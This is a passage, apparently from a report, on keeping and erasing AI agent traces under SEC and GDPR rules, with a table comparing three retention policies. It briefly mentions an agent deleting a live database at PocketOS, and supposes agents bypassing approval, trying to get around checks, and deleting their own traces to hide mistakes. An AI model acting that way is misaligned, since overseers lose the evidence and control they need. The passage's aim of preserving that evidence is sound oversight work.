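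Brokers face a similar risk under the SEC's amended Regulation S-P. As Saurack explains, a firm must notify customers within 30 days of discovering unauthorised access to their personal data, including through a breach at a vendor. A leak of stored traces could trigger this duty even if nobody had accessed the ledger.

An organisation can reduce the copying by storing a pointer in the trace, such as "R-1187, version 1", instead of the full text of a result. An investigator could then look up what the agent had read, provided the laboratory system keeps old versions. The pointers still need protection because they can show which patient an agent looked up, but a leak would reveal far less than a leak of full charts.

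A pointer shows what the system held, which may differ from what the agent received. Suppose a faulty tool drops the decimal point from a dose of 5.0 milligrams, and the agent enters 50. The pointer leads to the correct 5.0, so the agent appears to have made the mistake. A stored hash of the text the agent received would expose the difference, because it would not match the hash of the text in the chart.

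### Erasure requests under the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people ask an organisation to erase their personal data in some cases, such as when it no longer needs the data. The organisation normally has one month to respond. Under Article 17(3), it can refuse to the extent that EU or national law requires it to process the data, or if it needs the data for a legal claim.

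Whether a trace must be kept, and for how long, can differ for each kind of information in it. Suppose a former client asks a broker in Dublin to erase everything about her. EU market rules require the broker to keep data on orders and transactions for five years, so it can keep her recent trades. It can probably also keep the parts of the audit trail it needs to show that those records are accurate. But an agent looking for her account number may have copied a note about her divorce into its trace. If no law requires the broker to keep that note, the broker will usually have to erase it.

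A broker subject to both US and EU law cannot use Rule 17a-4, a US retention rule, to claim the legal-obligation exception in Article 17(3) of the GDPR, which covers only obligations under EU or member state law. It would need another ground for keeping the data. The AI Act's six-month minimum is EU law, but it applies only where data protection law does not provide otherwise, so it may not justify refusing every request for erasure.

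Erasure also affects the design of tamper-evident logs. If the text of a prompt is part of a hash chain, deleting it makes the chain impossible to verify. If the organisation instead stores the text elsewhere and puts only its hash in the chain, it can delete the text and still verify the chain.

A plain hash may still reveal the deleted value. A potassium result between 2.0 and 9.9, given to one decimal place, has only 80 possible values, so anyone with the hash could hash all 80 and find the match. The software should add a long random number, called a salt, to each value before hashing it, and store the salt with the text. Once the organisation has deleted both, guessing the value is no longer practical. Until then, the hash is probably personal data.

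### Three retention policies

An organisation could keep every trace for as long as it keeps the related record, keep only the traces of accepted changes, or keep hashes permanently and delete the content after a short period. The table shows what an investigator could establish two years later under each option, assuming the organisation that chose hashes deleted the content after six months.

| Question | Keep everything | Keep traces of accepted changes | Keep hashes, with content for six months |
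|---|---|---|---|
| What did Ruiz ask lab-7 to do? | The trace shows the request | The trace shows the request | The hash can only confirm whether a copy from elsewhere is genuine |
| Did lab-7 open the instrument file before proposing 0.40? | The trace shows the tool call | The trace shows the tool call | The investigator cannot tell from the hash |
| Why did lab-7 miss a 241st wrong result? | The trace shows whether it opened the relevant file | The trace helps only if the same session led to an accepted change | The investigator cannot tell from the hash |
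| Did an agent read charts unnecessarily in a session that changed nothing? | The trace shows each lookup | The organisation has deleted the trace | The hash shows that a session took place, but not what the agent read |
| Did an agent change a database without going through the approval process? | The trace shows the command | The organisation has deleted the trace | The hash shows that a session took place, but not what the agent did |

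Keeping every trace lets investigators answer the most questions, but it creates the largest store of sensitive data and is the hardest policy to defend under the GDPR, which requires organisations to keep personal data no longer than necessary. Even with a full record, an investigator cannot count on rerunning the session, because the vendor may have retired the model. The agent's written reasoning is also usually weaker evidence than its tool calls.

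It is better to keep the trace of every session in which an agent changed a record or tried to than to keep only the traces of accepted changes, which would discard some of the most important evidence. When the agent at PocketOS deleted the live database, nobody had accepted a change, so under the narrower policy the company would have had no reason to keep the trace. That policy would also discard the traces of the plant's 12 rejected corrections and any sign that an agent had repeatedly tried to get around a check.

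Hashes take up little space and reveal little, but nobody can use them to explain anything without the content. They are most useful when somebody else has a copy of that content. If Ruiz saved her request and the plant later disputes its wording, the hash can show whether her copy matches what lab-7 received.

A combination of these approaches would suit most regulated organisations. They could keep each tool call that changes or tries to change a record for as long as they keep the record itself, storing pointers to the data instead of copies. For read-only sessions, they could keep a short log of which records the agent opened. They could delete the full content of both sooner, unless a law, complaint or investigation required them to keep it. US brokers would be an exception, because they would need to keep prompts and outputs for at least three years while the status of that material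 is unsettled.

How long to keep the full content of traces depends on how long errors take to surface. A hospital may discover a false potassium result within hours, while a drug plant may learn of a wrong conversion factor only when a stability test fails a year later. Each can check its past errors to see how long discovery usually took. If a plant found nine in ten errors within ten months, deleting traces after six would often destroy the evidence before anyone knew to look. A separate program should delete the traces, because an agent that could delete its own could remove the evidence of its mistakes.
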